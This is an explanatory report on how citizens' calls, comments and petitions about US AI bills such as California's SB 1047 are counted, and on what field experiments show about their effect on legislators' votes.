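# Constituent calls, public comments and petitions on AI legislation

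## How citizens contact officials about a bill, and how the contact is counted

Legislatures in the United States now take up hundreds of bills on artificial intelligence each year. Members of the public have tried to influence some of them by calling and writing to legislators and governors, sending comments to federal agencies and signing petitions. The best-known cases since 2023 are SB 1047, a California safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024; a proposed federal moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, which the Senate struck from a budget bill in July 2025; the comments that the White House collected in 2025 for its AI Action Plan; and the Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter of October 2025 that campaigners followed with calls to Congress in 2026. Campaigners often cite the number of calls, comments or signatures as evidence of public will. The strength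 of that evidence depends on who received the messages and who counted them.

### Four channels

Constituent contact is a call, email, letter or visit to an elected official from someone the official represents. Most of it goes to legislators while a bill is in committee or on its way to a floor vote. No law requires a legislator to log a message, answer it or give it any weight.

In California, organizations and individuals can also send a committee a formal position letter before it hears a bill, stating support or opposition, usually through an online portal. Committee staff then write a public analysis of the bill and list the supporters and opponents at the end. Unlike a phone call, a position letter therefore leaves a public record of who took which side at each hearing. The list is a poor measure of how many people or firms are on each side, though, because a trade association with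 thousands of member firms takes up one line, the same as a charity with two employees. Some committees name individual letter-writers, while others give only a total. Congress publishes no equivalent list.

Once both chambers have passed a bill, only the governor is left to persuade. A governor can sign or veto it, and in California a bill also becomes law if the governor does nothing by the deadline. For SB 1047 that deadline was September 30, 2024, and *Join the SB 1047 coalition*, a guide from the bill's supporters, listed ways to reach Governor Newsom before then. Callers dialed the governor's office and pressed 1, then 6. On the governor's website, supporters chose "An Active Bill", picked SB 1047 from a list and selected "Pro". People could also email a letter to the governor's legislative unit, and the guide offered no template because letters work best when each is different. Because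 the web form records the stance in its own field, staff can total support and opposition without reading the messages.

Citizens can also comment to federal agencies when the executive branch is carrying out a law or making policy without a new one. The legal weight of a comment depends on what the agency has published. If it has published a proposed rule, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires it to take comments and explain the final rule. Courts have read that as a duty to answer significant comments, which the Supreme Court restated in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015). A comment is significant, roughly, if it raises a point that, if true, would call for a change in the rule. If an agency ignores a significant comment, a court may throw the rule out. The agency has to answer each significant point only once, even if ten thousand people submit it.

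A request for information carries no such duty. The agency asks for views before it has proposed anything, and it may use or set aside what it receives. Both kinds of comment go into a docket, the agency's file on the matter, and the two dockets can look much the same to an outsider. The invitation to comment on the AI Action Plan was a request for information.

Petitions and open letters can be addressed to anyone, at any stage of a bill. Their organizers write the text, host the list of signatures and report the total, and signers need not live in any particular district, state or country. Nobody has to reply to a petition to Congress, and it may never reach a legislator's office unless someone delivers it or the campaign persuades signers to call.

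### One call through a congressional office

Someone who called a House office in late 2025 to object to a federal override of state AI laws may well have been reading from a script. One source of scripts is 5 Calls, an openly progressive calling service. According to its *About Us*, Nick O'Neill and Rebecca Kaufman founded it in late 2016, and it is now a non-profit that researches issues, writes scripts and collects officials' phone numbers. Users choose an issue and enter a location, and the site or app shows them the right officials' numbers one at a time. 5 Calls' *Getting started* tells users to mark the result of each call to bring up the next number. The script on state AI laws, in 5 Calls' *Protect State-Level AI Regulation*, takes well under a minute to read. It has the caller give a name, city and ZIP code and demand that the member oppose any provision blocking state regulation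 of AI.

Resistbot offers a similar service for people who would rather write. A user texts a keyword to a short number and types a message, which the service delivers electronically, by fax or by post. The fact-checking site Snopes tried it twice in 2020. Its article *Does Texting ‘RBG’ to 50409 Send a Letter to Your Senators?* reported that first-time users had to verify their identity by email and give a mailing address, which the bot used to find their district and state.

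Whoever answers the phone, typically an intern or a staff assistant, does a light check of whether the caller is a constituent. The Congressional Management Foundation's *How to Deal with a High Volume of Incoming Communications*, which advises offices, encourages staff to take a name, address and email address, and over the phone they rely on the caller's word for all three. Voicemails get the same check, which is why the scripts in 5 Calls' *Constituent Services* and on its other pages tell people to leave a full street address if they want the message tallied.

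The best data on how congressional offices log these contacts come from *Managing constituent correspondence*, for which the political scientist Claire Abernathy surveyed and interviewed staff in 107 House offices in 2013 and 2014. Practices varied, and one member told her "there are 435 different ways it's done." Office software logs emails automatically, and 95 percent of the offices recorded every letter and email. Staff have to enter phone calls by hand, and 79 percent of offices did so. In the rest, a call left no record. 5 Calls nevertheless tells its users that calling has by far the most impact and that email is a last resort. That advice could be right even though fewer offices record calls, since a ringing phone takes up a staffer's time in a way that an email does not.

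What offices record about a contact matters as much as whether they record it. In Abernathy's sample, 89 percent of offices tagged each contact with an issue, but only 65 percent noted which side the constituent was on. Given the share that logged phone calls, between 44 and 65 percent of offices must have both logged calls and noted positions. The rest would at best have recorded our caller under "AI" or "technology", just as they would someone who called to support the override.

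A single tag for AI can put callers with different requests in the same tally. The script in 5 Calls' *Demand Federal Regulation of AI* (2026) lists six requests, ranging from a pause on advanced AI development to oversight of the land, water and energy that data centers use. Each caller picks up to three, so two people can read from the same script and ask for entirely different things.

Most offices then circulate a mail report, a regular summary of what has come in. In this report, 34 percent of Abernathy's offices listed every issue, 49 percent listed only the top issues by volume, and 17 percent listed no issues. If an office lists only the top issues, a few dozen calls about AI will not appear in the report in a week when thousands of people call about health care. Only nine offices said they counted supporters and opponents separately.

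Offices also vary in whether the member sees any of this. In February 2025 Representative Tom Suozzi, a New York Democrat, told CBS News that staff reported the number of calls to him every day, and he could name the top two subjects. A spokesman for Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina similarly told Danielle Battaglia, in *Voters jam lawmakers' phone lines, inboxes over Musk*, that the office logs, aggregates and relays everything. Staff who spoke to researchers for LegBranch's *Staff perspectives on the state of constituent correspondence in the U.S. Congress* were less positive. They described constituents' opinions as having minimal value for policy, and said that these reached members through mail reports or conversations with policy staff. An office may keep a complete log and still ignore it, and whether contact changes votes is a question for experiments.

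Abernathy's figures are more than a decade old and cover a quarter of the House and none of the Senate. Offices have since handled far more calls and messages, and may now record them more carefully. The figures are still a reason to doubt the common suggestion in campaign material that members see a running count of constituents for and against a bill.

### Who counts, and in what units

There is no public register of calls to Congress. *El Salvador prison fiasco drives huge call volume to Congress* (All Rise News, April 2025) noted that reporters and researchers have no central source of switchboard data, and the Freedom of Information Act does not cover Congress. The Senate's sergeant at arms, who provides the chamber's technology support, is the official best placed to publish a total. Hemingway (2026), in *Testimony of the Honorable Jennifer A. Hemingway*, told the appropriations subcommittee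 that the Senate Post Office had processed more than 4.1 million pieces of postal mail in a year, but gave no figure for calls. Hemingway (2025), in *Testimony of the Honorable Jennifer A. Hemingway*, also gave the subcommittee no figure, three months after callers had overwhelmed the Senate's phones.

The campaigns are therefore the main source. 5 Calls says on its App Store page that its users have made over 10 million calls. Resistbot Action Fund's *Keep Resistbot Operating*, a fundraising page, lists nearly 10 million users since 2017 and over 40 million letters to Congress. These totals may well be right, but they come from the organizations' own records and appear on pages meant to attract users or money. They are also in different units. Resistbot's two figures work out to about four letters per user. Since one text can go to two senators and a representative, the typical user may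 have written once or twice in nine years.

The safest unit to count is the contact, meaning one message to one office. Someone who calls their representative and both senators about a bill makes three contacts. If they also sign a petition, that adds a signature but possibly no contact. Campaigners have good reason to encourage repeat calls. Julie Carr Smyth (2025) reported for the Associated Press, in *Senate offices receive ‘unusually high volume’ of calls in Trump’s first weeks*, that a popular social media post early that year urged people to make six calls a day, two to each of their three lawmakers. A thousand people who followed that advice for one working week would make 30,000 calls. 5 Calls tells users that they can call right back if an office cannot tally several issues in one conversation. Repeat calls are not improper, but nobody can tell from the total number of calls how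 many citizens made them without knowing how often each one called.

### The Senate's phones in February 2025

The first weeks of Donald Trump's second term are a rare period for which a campaign's count of calls can be compared with an official one. The calls were about Cabinet nominees, Elon Musk and the Department of Government Efficiency, not AI. On February 5, Senator Lisa Murkowski of Alaska posted that the Senate phone system was receiving around 1,600 calls a minute, up from the usual 40. O'Neill compared this with 5 Calls' data and told All Rise News that the service had peaked at 236 completed calls a minute the day before.

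The division is simple:

236 ÷ 1,600 = 14.75 percent

The share is therefore about 15 percent of calls. A notice from the sergeant at arms, which Battaglia obtained from Senator Thom Tillis's office, gave a range of 1,500 to 1,600 calls a minute, against a normal 25 to 40. At 1,500 calls a minute, the share is 15.7 percent. Murkowski's number very likely also came from the sergeant at arms, so the notice is not really a second measurement.

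The larger problem is that the two figures measure different things. The 236 is the count for the busiest minute of one day, while the 1,600 is a round figure published the next day for an unstated duration. 5 Calls also directs people to House members, and sometimes to governors and attorneys general, whereas Murkowski was describing the Senate alone. If the app's users made two calls to senators for every one to a representative, only about 157 of the 236 would have gone to the Senate, and the share would fall below 10 percent. The estimate could just as plausibly be too low. 5 Calls thinks its true share may be double, or nearly 30 percent, because people copy its scripts onto Instagram and TikTok and their followers then call the switchboard directly, which the app cannot count. A range of 10 to 30 percent therefore reflects the evidence better than a single figure of 15 percent.

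The Senate figure has its own weakness, because it counts all calls arriving at the system, including many that did not get through. One furloughed contractor in Wisconsin told Smyth that it had taken four attempts over five days to leave a message for Senator Ron Johnson. Every redial after a busy signal may have added to the total. If the rate held for an eight-hour day, the Senate would have received 768,000 calls. That would represent 768,000 people if each called once, or 192,000 if each followed the six-a-day post, which means four Senate calls per person. Redialing would lower the number of people further.

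When calls came in at 1,600 a minute, Senate offices could have logged only a fraction of them. Spread evenly, that is 16 calls a minute for each senator. A Senate voicemail box holds about 1,000 messages, so a box taking every call would have filled in a little over an hour. After that, callers got a busy signal or gave up, as one woman in Ohio said in the Dayton Daily News article *High call volume crashes U.S. Senate phones*. Past a certain point, an office's tally is limited by how many calls its staff can answer, however many people call.

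No one outside the Senate can say who the other 85 percent were. Presumably some came through rival campaigns, some looked up the number themselves, and some just wanted help with a lost benefit check. A spokeswoman for Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio blamed "Democrat dark money groups" for the volume. The figures neither support nor refute that, since they measure only the number of calls, not what prompted them.

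It also doesn't show what the calls were about. 5 Calls does sort its own calls by topic, and *Beyond Musk, Senators face another budget bill foe*, in All Rise News, gives the results for the last week of May 2025. The House had just passed the budget bill that contained the moratorium on state AI laws. The leading topic, with 17,600 calls, was a clause limiting judges' power to enforce contempt rulings. The fifth, with 7,142, was a catch-all for the bill's other "harmful provisions". None of the five headings mentioned AI, so it is unclear whether any of those 7,142 calls raised the moratorium.

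## What experiments had found about contact and votes before AI bills

Even a perfect count of calls would not show whether they changed any votes. Constituents call most when an issue is in the news, and by then party leaders, lobbyists and donors are usually pressing legislators too. A vote that follows many calls may have the same cause as the calls.

### Why a vote after many calls proves little

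Advocates like to cite Superfund, the federal program for cleaning up toxic waste. *Talking to Congress*, a review written for the research program AI Safety Camp, presents it as a clear example of what constituents can do. In 1984 the House passed a $10 billion cleanup bill by 323 to 53, but it failed in the Senate. A similar bill met steep opposition in the House in 1985, and a much weaker one replaced it. The Sierra Club then mobilized its members in more than 200 districts, and after five months of pressure the House passed a stronger version by 391 to 33.

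The Sierra Club's campaign may well have mattered, but nobody can observe how the House would have voted in 1985 without it. A gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in December 1984 and put toxic chemicals in the news. Most House members had also voted for a strong bill a year earlier, without five months of letters.

What campaigners want to know is their counterfactual influence, the difference between what a legislator did and what the same legislator would have done without the contact. Write Y(1) for a legislator's vote if constituents call and Y(0) for the vote if they don't, counting a yes as 1 and a no as 0. The influence of the calls is Y(1) − Y(0), and only one of the two ever happens. Comparing legislators who got calls with legislators who got none gives something else:

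observed difference = average effect on those called + (average Y(0) among those called − average Y(0) among the rest)

The term in brackets is the bias. It is positive if a campaign sends its calls to legislators who already lean toward its position, and negative if angry constituents mostly call legislators who disagree with them.

During the pandemic, New Hampshire's legislature opened an online portal for comments on bills. Citizens Count's *Want to influence votes in the NH House?* compared the submissions with committee votes. On most bills the submissions seemed to have no effect, or possibly a negative one, though they may have had some influence on lesser-known and less partisan bills. A negative bias may explain this result, since people probably write in when a bill is in trouble or has already split the parties. Public support is unlikely to drive legislators away.

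Random assignment removes the bias. If a lottery decides which legislators hear from constituents, then party, district and prior opinion will on average be the same in both groups, and so will Y(0). The term in brackets then averages zero, leaving the effect of contact plus chance. Chance matters less as the number of legislators grows, but a legislature has a limited number of members. Political scientists have run many randomized experiments on voter turnout but few on legislators. Gerber and Green (2016), in *Field Experiments on Voter Mobilization*, name only a handful on anything other than turnout.

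### Emails in New Hampshire and calls in Michigan

Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University led the two best-known experiments on constituent contact. For the first, published in 2009, he worked with a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire. *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023), a review by the education advocacy group 50CAN, describes the design. Bergan randomly assigned 120 of New Hampshire's 424 state legislators to a treatment group or a control group. The coalition's email software then asked supporters to write only to legislators in the treatment group, and Bergan tracked two pivotal votes.

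Bergan (2023) recalled in *Contacting your legislator?* that the emails had raised support on those votes by an estimated 20 percentage points. The average legislator received only about three emails, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, an essay on whether such campaigns are worth the effort. Such a large effect from so few emails is plausible because each New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people and may rarely hear from any of them about a bill.

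Bergan suspected that phone calls would have more effect than email. The paper's conclusion cited polls in which legislators said they paid more attention to calls and visits than to email. Better Democracy NZ reposted that conclusion in *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009). In *Call Your Legislator*, Bergan and Cole (2014) tested calls on all 148 members of the Michigan legislature. The calls concerned a 2011 bill requiring every school district to adopt a policy against bullying.

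The researchers grouped the legislators by chamber, party, sponsorship of the bill, earlier votes on bullying and the partisan lean of the district, then randomly assigned them within each group. Legislators in the control group were to get no calls from the campaign, and each of the others was to get 22, 33 or 65. A consulting firm phoned constituents, read them a short description of the bill and offered to connect them to their legislator immediately. The callers were therefore real constituents, but few would have called that day on their own. The firm spread the calls evenly over two weeks.

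Legislators in the three groups that were due to get calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill than those in the control group. The target number of calls made no detectable difference. In *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, Bergan (2015) suggested that a handful of calls may be enough because state legislators seldom hear from constituents outside the most prominent issues. That could be right, but with 148 legislators split into four groups, each group had only a few dozen members, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between 22 calls and 65.

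Bergan and Cole also tested whether the effect of contact differed by ten characteristics of legislators, including party, gender, closeness of the last election and whether the legislator was in a final term. Only party showed a statistically significant difference, and it was no longer significant once they corrected for running ten tests. If no real differences exist, ten independent tests at the usual 5 percent level have about a 40 percent chance of producing at least one false positive.

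Both headline figures are imprecise. Suppose that Bergan split the 120 New Hampshire legislators evenly and that about half supported the bill. The standard error, the typical size of a difference that chance alone would produce between the two groups, would be

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 60 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 60) ≈ 0.09

or about nine percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval around the estimate of 20 would run from about 2 to 38. Adjusting for party and past votes would narrow that, but not enough to turn 20 into a number anyone should plan around. The Michigan estimate is probably about as rough. Small experiments also tend to exaggerate the effects they find, because only a large estimate reaches statistical significance and journals prefer to publish significant results. The true effects are more likely to be below 20 and 12 points than above them.

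### Telling legislators what their districts think

People who call legislators as part of a campaign are not a random sample of their district. Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, tested the effect of survey results instead of campaign calls. They surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals for a special session in the summer of 2008 and sent district-level results to a randomly chosen half of the legislature. Those legislators were much more likely than the rest to vote in line with their constituents.

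This differs from the 12 and 20 points because the New Hampshire and Michigan campaigns pushed every legislator toward yes. In New Mexico, the survey could push a legislator either way, depending on what the district thought, so it affected agreement with constituents, not support for the governor. The legislators evidently did not know what their districts wanted and cared enough to adjust when they found out.

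Legislators also talk to each other. Coppock (2015), in *Information Spillovers*, reanalyzed the New Mexico data and found signs that the survey results had reached members who were not supposed to get them. If that happened, the control group was partly treated, and comparing the two groups understates the effect. Coppock put the total effect at about twice the original estimate. The Michigan experiment had the same weakness, since legislators who took calls about bullying sat in the same caucuses as those who did not. Spillovers would bias its 12-point estimate downward, counteracting the tendency of small studies to overestimate effects.

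### Experiments in which lobbying did nothing

Later experiments in state legislatures mostly tested lobbyists and found weaker effects. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reported four experiments run between 2016 and 2018 in one Southern and one Northern legislature. In each, a lobbyist gave randomly chosen legislators information about real bills that the lobbyist's side wanted passed.

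| Lobbyist and method | Legislators | Outcome | Effect in percentage points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' advocate, in person | 81 | Cosponsoring a bill | −1.2 (2.1) |
| College lobbyist, email | 210 | Supportive tweet | −1.4 (1.4) |
| College lobbyist, email and post | 206 | Supportive tweet | −0.9 (1.7) |
| President of a college association, email | 196 | Supportive tweet | 0.0 (0.0) |

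No legislator in either group in the bottom row tweeted, so that result is less impressive than it looks. Tweets were also rare in the other two college experiments. In both, the lobbyist asked the control group to tweet as well, so the comparison tested only the effect of the added research.

The veterans' experiment is the most informative of the four. The advocate, a disabled veteran and former legislative intern, met 22 of the 24 legislators on his list in their offices, which is more attention than almost any constituent gets. Even so, the confidence interval runs from about −5 to 3 points, which rules out an effect as large as the one on cosponsorship in Michigan. A legislative staffer gave the same briefings to other members, and Camp and colleagues conclude that the staffer did persuade them. But the adjusted estimate is 4.0 points with a standard error of 3.1, so chance could easily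 account for it.

None of this contradicts Bergan, because lobbyists' fact sheets inform legislators about a policy, whereas constituents' calls inform them about their district. Camp and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Alan Yan that compared calls from an interest group's staff with calls from constituents. It found some evidence that constituents' calls made state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, but the staff's calls did not. Setting also seems to matter. In *Social Lobbying* (2022), Christian Grose and colleagues had a lobbying firm randomize its approaches in a state legislature, and the firm won more public support for its position when it met people outside the office. According to Camp and colleagues, the gain was 12 points on an education budget item, and the same pitch in the capitol building had no such effect.

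Camp and colleagues also raise what statisticians call the piranha problem, which is that many factors can't all have large, consistent and independent effects on the same outcome. Studies have reported that lobbying, party leaders, press coverage and public pressure influence the same votes, but there is only so much variation in votes to explain. Legislators must ignore most of what they hear most of the time, including calls from constituents. A 12-point effect on a low-profile bill in Michigan may therefore be real but still be weak evidence about the effect on the next bill.

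### What staff say, and what they know

There are no comparable experiments on votes in Congress. Advocates mostly rely on surveys of congressional staff, the best known of which come from the Congressional Management Foundation. According to *Writing Your Representatives*, staff in the foundation's 2011 survey ranked in-person visits first, followed by individual messages from constituents, lobbyists, and form messages. Most said even form messages had some influence. They saw little difference between letters, emails and calls, but ranked calls last of the three, which does not support 5 Calls' advice to treat email as a last resort. The American Geophysical Union told its members that the foundation's 2017 study also put visits at the top (AGU, 2017).

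Campaign groups quote the surveys freely. Public Citizen's *Personalized emails are key to boosting grassroots influence* reports that 88 percent of staff said personalized emails influence the member they work for, though only 19 percent said they have a lot of positive influence. ModernAction, a letter-writing service, gives 92 percent for individual messages to undecided lawmakers and 56 percent for form letters, without naming the survey. The review *Talking to Congress* reports that in 70 percent of offices, fewer than 50 personalized messages would be enough to get an undecided member to take the action requested, but later says that 50 messages can get an office to *consider* taking the action. The second claim is much weaker, and a staffer could agree to it far more easily.

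It is also hard to know how far to believe staff on this, because few people who work for an elected official will tell a surveyor that constituents don't count. Two experiments on access show the problem. In a study from 2000, which 50CAN describes, 69 congressional schedulers and senior staff drew up a mock calendar for their member, knowing that researchers were watching. They favored constituents and gave no significant advantage to political action committees, which fund campaigns. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman later ran a field experiment in which an organization asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. They reported for the Scholars Strategy Network that donors gained access more readily than ordinary constituents.

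Officials discount some messages from people who disagree with them. When Daniel Butler and Adam Dynes asked state and local officials to rate the writer of an invented letter, the officials thought writers who disagreed with them knew less about the subject. Bergan and two colleagues found the same when they tested local officials on the minimum wage. Officials rated writers who disagreed with them lower on all five measures, including sincerity, and were more inclined to suspect a form letter. Citing a study made the writer seem better informed.

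The volume of messages may also be losing its influence. A thousand letters once showed that a thousand people had each gone to some trouble. The political scientist John Cluverius argues that legislators no longer learn much from the total because email has made sending one more message almost effortless. Public Affairs Council's *High-Volume Messaging ‘No Longer Works’* passed this warning on to campaign organizers. Software that can write a different letter for every sender will make it even easier to look sincere.

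Staff and members also misjudge what their constituents think. Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, surveyed state legislators and candidates in 2012 and 2014 and compared their guesses about their districts with estimates from polling. Across 3,765 surveys, politicians of both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were, by more than 20 points on gun control. Republicans were further off. On average, Republican politicians believed their constituents opposed same-sex marriage by three to one even where most supported it.

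Broockman and Skovron suspect that politicians overestimate how conservative their constituents are partly because of who contacts them. In 2008 Republican citizens were 39 percent more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their House member's office to express an opinion, and they were especially likely to contact fellow Republicans. This evidence is a correlation, and the imbalance may have changed since, as the callers of February 2025 suggest. In 2019 Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes reported similar errors among senior congressional staff. Aides who relied more on conservative and business groups for policy information were less accurate. In Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public*, political scientist Alex Furnas describes newer work that found less of a conservative lean and that the main error was people assuming the public agreed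 with them.

Contact can therefore mislead legislators as well as inform them. The New Mexico legislators moved closer to their districts' views after receiving a proper survey, but a legislator who treats 40 phone calls as a survey would shift toward the views of whoever organized the calls.

### Four ways contact could work

The experiments show that contact can change votes but provide little evidence of how. At least four explanations are possible, and they lead to different expectations about AI bills.

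Contact may simply inform a legislator who doesn't know what the district thinks. In that case a few calls should do nearly as much as many, a good poll should work as well as calls, and the effect should shrink as an issue becomes familiar. The New Mexico result and the flat response to extra calls in Michigan both fit this explanation. So does a 1963 study by Warren Miller and Donald Stokes, cited in *Talking to Congress*. It measured how closely House members' beliefs about their districts matched real opinion. The correlation was 0.19 on foreign affairs and 0.17 on social welfare, but 0.63 on civil rights, then the most charged issue in the country. Members had much less left to learn about civil rights. An obscure AI bill is more like foreign affairs or social welfare, at least until it gets prominent news coverage.

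Legislators may also take calls as a warning about the next election. If so, they should respond to the number of calls and to evidence that callers will remember the vote. The effect should be largest in close seats and near an election, and smallest for members who are retiring. Bergan and Cole found no such pattern, though they had too few legislators to rule one out. Matsusaka (2025) compared legislators' votes on particular laws with their constituents' votes on the same laws in referendums. The results gave little support to the idea that fear of losing office makes legislators vote as their constituents want, and more support to the idea that voters pick legislators who already agree with them. However, research cited in *Talking to Congress* found that legislators who often depart from their district's views tend to get a smaller share of the vote in the next election, so the electoral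 risk is real even if legislators respond to it less than one would expect.

A legislator who already wants to vote a certain way, but fears the party leadership or a donor, may use the calls as cover. If so, contact should sway only legislators who were already leaning that way and have no effect on firm opponents, which fits the finding that officials discount writers they disagree with. Legislators' public statements would also be poor evidence of influence, because a legislator who only needed cover would credit the calls just as one who changed position because of them would.

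Finally, contact may change what an office spends time on without changing anyone's position. This would show up in cosponsored bills, hearings and amendments well before any floor vote, so an experiment that recorded only final votes would miss it. Volume relative to other issues should matter here, since many offices list only the top few issues in their mail reports. The evidence is thin. *Talking to Congress* cites research in which staff were more likely to see a group as relevant to a policy if it had been contacting the office. In *Getting a High Heel in the Door*, Wiener found that a women's group could change which state legislators answered its meeting requests by signaling that it had mobilized constituents, with different effects on men and women. An effect on meetings may not carry over to votes.

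### How far the results carry over to AI bills

These results are hard to apply to legislators with larger districts. A member of the Michigan House represents roughly 90,000 people and a member of the US House about 760,000. Scaled by population, the 22 calls in Michigan would become about 185 for a member of the US House, and the three emails in New Hampshire would become 760. These estimates differ by a factor of four, which is a good reason not to trust either. The same problem can arise with state bills, since a California state senator represents nearly a million people, more than a member of the US House does.

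The number of competing messages probably matters more than population. House offices typically received 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week in 2013, according to Abernathy's figures, and *Writing Your Representatives* guesses that they now get about 3,000. Three emails can stand out in New Hampshire but would not appear in a congressional office's mail report.

Changing individual votes doesn't always change the outcome. If calls raise the chance of a yes by 12 points for each of ten undecided legislators, the campaign gains 1.2 votes on average. That is enough to pass a bill that is one vote short, but not to change the result for one that passes 391 to 33. *Writing Your Representatives* tries to model all of this, and estimates a median of 17,000 messages to change an outcome in the Michigan legislature and 2.2 million in Congress, with a 90 percent interval for Congress of 810,000 to 17 million.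 Even that interval is probably too narrow, because the model relies on two experiments that each covered one bill. The model also doubles the number of messages needed in Congress to account for the greater attention Congress gets, but that multiplier is a guess.

The two bills also drew unusually little campaigning. Some Michigan Republicans objected to the bullying bill and at least one conservative Christian group opposed it, but Bergan and Cole found little else, and the parties had no settled positions. Bergan warned that the effects of contact would presumably be smaller on issues with more publicity and clearer party divisions. The major AI bills have had heavy lobbying and wide press coverage, often with organized callers on only one side and paid advocates on both.

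Studies of Congress give mixed guidance about such fights. Lee, Pomirchy and Schonfeld, in *Does the U.S. Congress Respond to Public Opinion on Trade?*, followed members' positions on the North American Free Trade Agreement up to the vote of November 1993. Although the agreement was among the most prominent legislation, members did not shift as opinion in their districts shifted, and interest groups may have been the main influence. By contrast, *Special Interest Groups Versus Voters and the Political Economics of Attention* (2024) analyzed 666 House votes from 2005 to 2018 and found that publicity helps voters. The more money representatives received from groups that opposed their constituents' preferences, the more often they voted against those preferences, and the link was stronger when a natural disaster or similar event had drawn attention away from politics. Press coverage of an AI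 bill may therefore weaken lobbyists' influence somewhat, though it also leaves callers with less to tell a legislator who has already taken a side.

None of the experiments included a governor. Random assignment requires many officials who face the same choice, but only one governor decides whether to sign a given bill.

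## Calls and petitions to governors: California's SB 1047 in 2024 and later state laws

Evidence about governors has to come from the histories of particular bills. SB 1047 has the fullest record of any AI bill, with calls, letters and petitions from both sides.

### What the bill required and how it reached Newsom

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, aimed SB 1047 at AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, test whether a model could cause critical harm and be able to shut down every copy under their control. Critical harm, in the draft that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed in June 2024, included mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon and cyberattacks on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. Developers could not have released a model that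 posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and created CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*.

The encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* gives the bill's dates and votes. Wiener introduced the bill on February 7, 2024, and the Senate passed it 32–1 on May 21. He amended it heavily on August 15 after advice from industry. The Assembly passed it 48–16 on August 28, and the Senate accepted the changes 30–9. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, a day before the deadline. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. The bill had received six fewer than the 54 votes needed in the 80-seat Assembly, so from the end of August its fate depended in practice on Newsom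 alone.

### How many people asked him to sign

Almost everything on record about the volume of support for SB 1047 comes from one press release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. These three groups were the bill's sponsors, which in California means outside organizations that promote a bill. They wrote that over 4,000 supporters had called the governor's office in September and that over 7,000 people had signed a petition run by the advocacy group Accountable Tech.

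The sponsors did not explain how they counted the calls. Their guide, *Join the SB 1047 coalition*, gave the governor's ordinary phone number, and a campaign has no way to log calls people dial themselves. The figure of 4,000 may come from a separate calling tool or from supporters who reported back, and it could be too high or too low. The governor's office does not appear to have published its own count, although its web form recorded each writer's stance.

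If the figure of 4,000 calls is right, it works out to about 210 each working day between Labor Day and the veto. The total is roughly one call for every 10,000 Californians. The smallest dose in Bergan and Cole's Michigan experiment was 22 calls to a legislator with about 90,000 constituents. Matching that rate in California would have taken about 9,500 calls. This comparison by population is crude, but it gives no reason to think that 4,000 calls were overwhelming.

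The petitions are even weaker evidence because signers could live anywhere. A smaller petition on Change.org, *Governor Newsom*, dates from September 6 and shows 154 signatures. The coalition asked people in its guide to both call and sign, so many callers probably also signed. The number of people who called, signed or did both could be anywhere from 7,000 to about 11,000.

The sponsors also listed "77% of California voters", a figure from polling, among the bill's supporters. Applied to the state's roughly 22 million registered voters, that would be about 17 million people, or more than 4,000 for each caller. Supporters quoted the poll to Newsom throughout September, so he could learn little about public opinion from the calls, only that some people cared enough to make them.

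### Who asked him to veto it

Opponents relied more on organizations than on individual callers. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) sent Newsom a veto request on September 6 on behalf of 14 groups, including associations of advertisers, venture capitalists and technology companies. Eight groups had already signed a letter that the industry coalition Chamber of Progress announced on August 28, before the Assembly voted (*Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill*, 2024). The Silicon Valley Leadership Group signed both letters, so together they represented 21 organizations.

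Chamber of Progress had also started an online petition in June, according to *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024), a political newsletter, but no signature count seems to have survived. The veto campaign's best-documented mass effort is an open letter, *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, which listed 228 signatories in mid-September. At least four names appear twice, so no more than 224 people signed. Six people at one startup, Kindo, account for nine of the entries. Not all the signers were Newsom's constituents, since they included AI researcher Yann LeCun of New York University, an academic at Oxford and the president of a Linux club in northern France.

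The letter's website also collected messages to the governor. Most warned in general terms that the bill would stifle innovation or open-source AI. Jeffrey Quesnelle, who founded the AI company Nous Research, wrote that it had begun moving its offices out of California because of the bill. A governor may well give one message like that more weight than dozens of scripted calls, because it describes a specific loss to the state.

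Earlier, while the bill was still in the legislature, the startup incubator Y Combinator sent lawmakers a letter. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports that more than 130 founders signed it, while ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reports over 140 companies. The outlets may have counted different things or seen different versions of the letter. Meta and Google also wrote letters.

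On July 1 Wiener complained to Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that they were spreading falsehoods to founders through letters, podcasts, social media posts and a website. In his *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), he denied that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee misuse, that the bill would in effect ban open-source releases, and that companies could escape it by leaving the state. Wiener was defending his own bill, but he had a point about prison, since perjury requires a knowing lie. A founder who wrote to Sacramento out of fear of jail was repeating the organizers' reading of the bill, and supporters who read from a script may likewise have been repeating someone else's.

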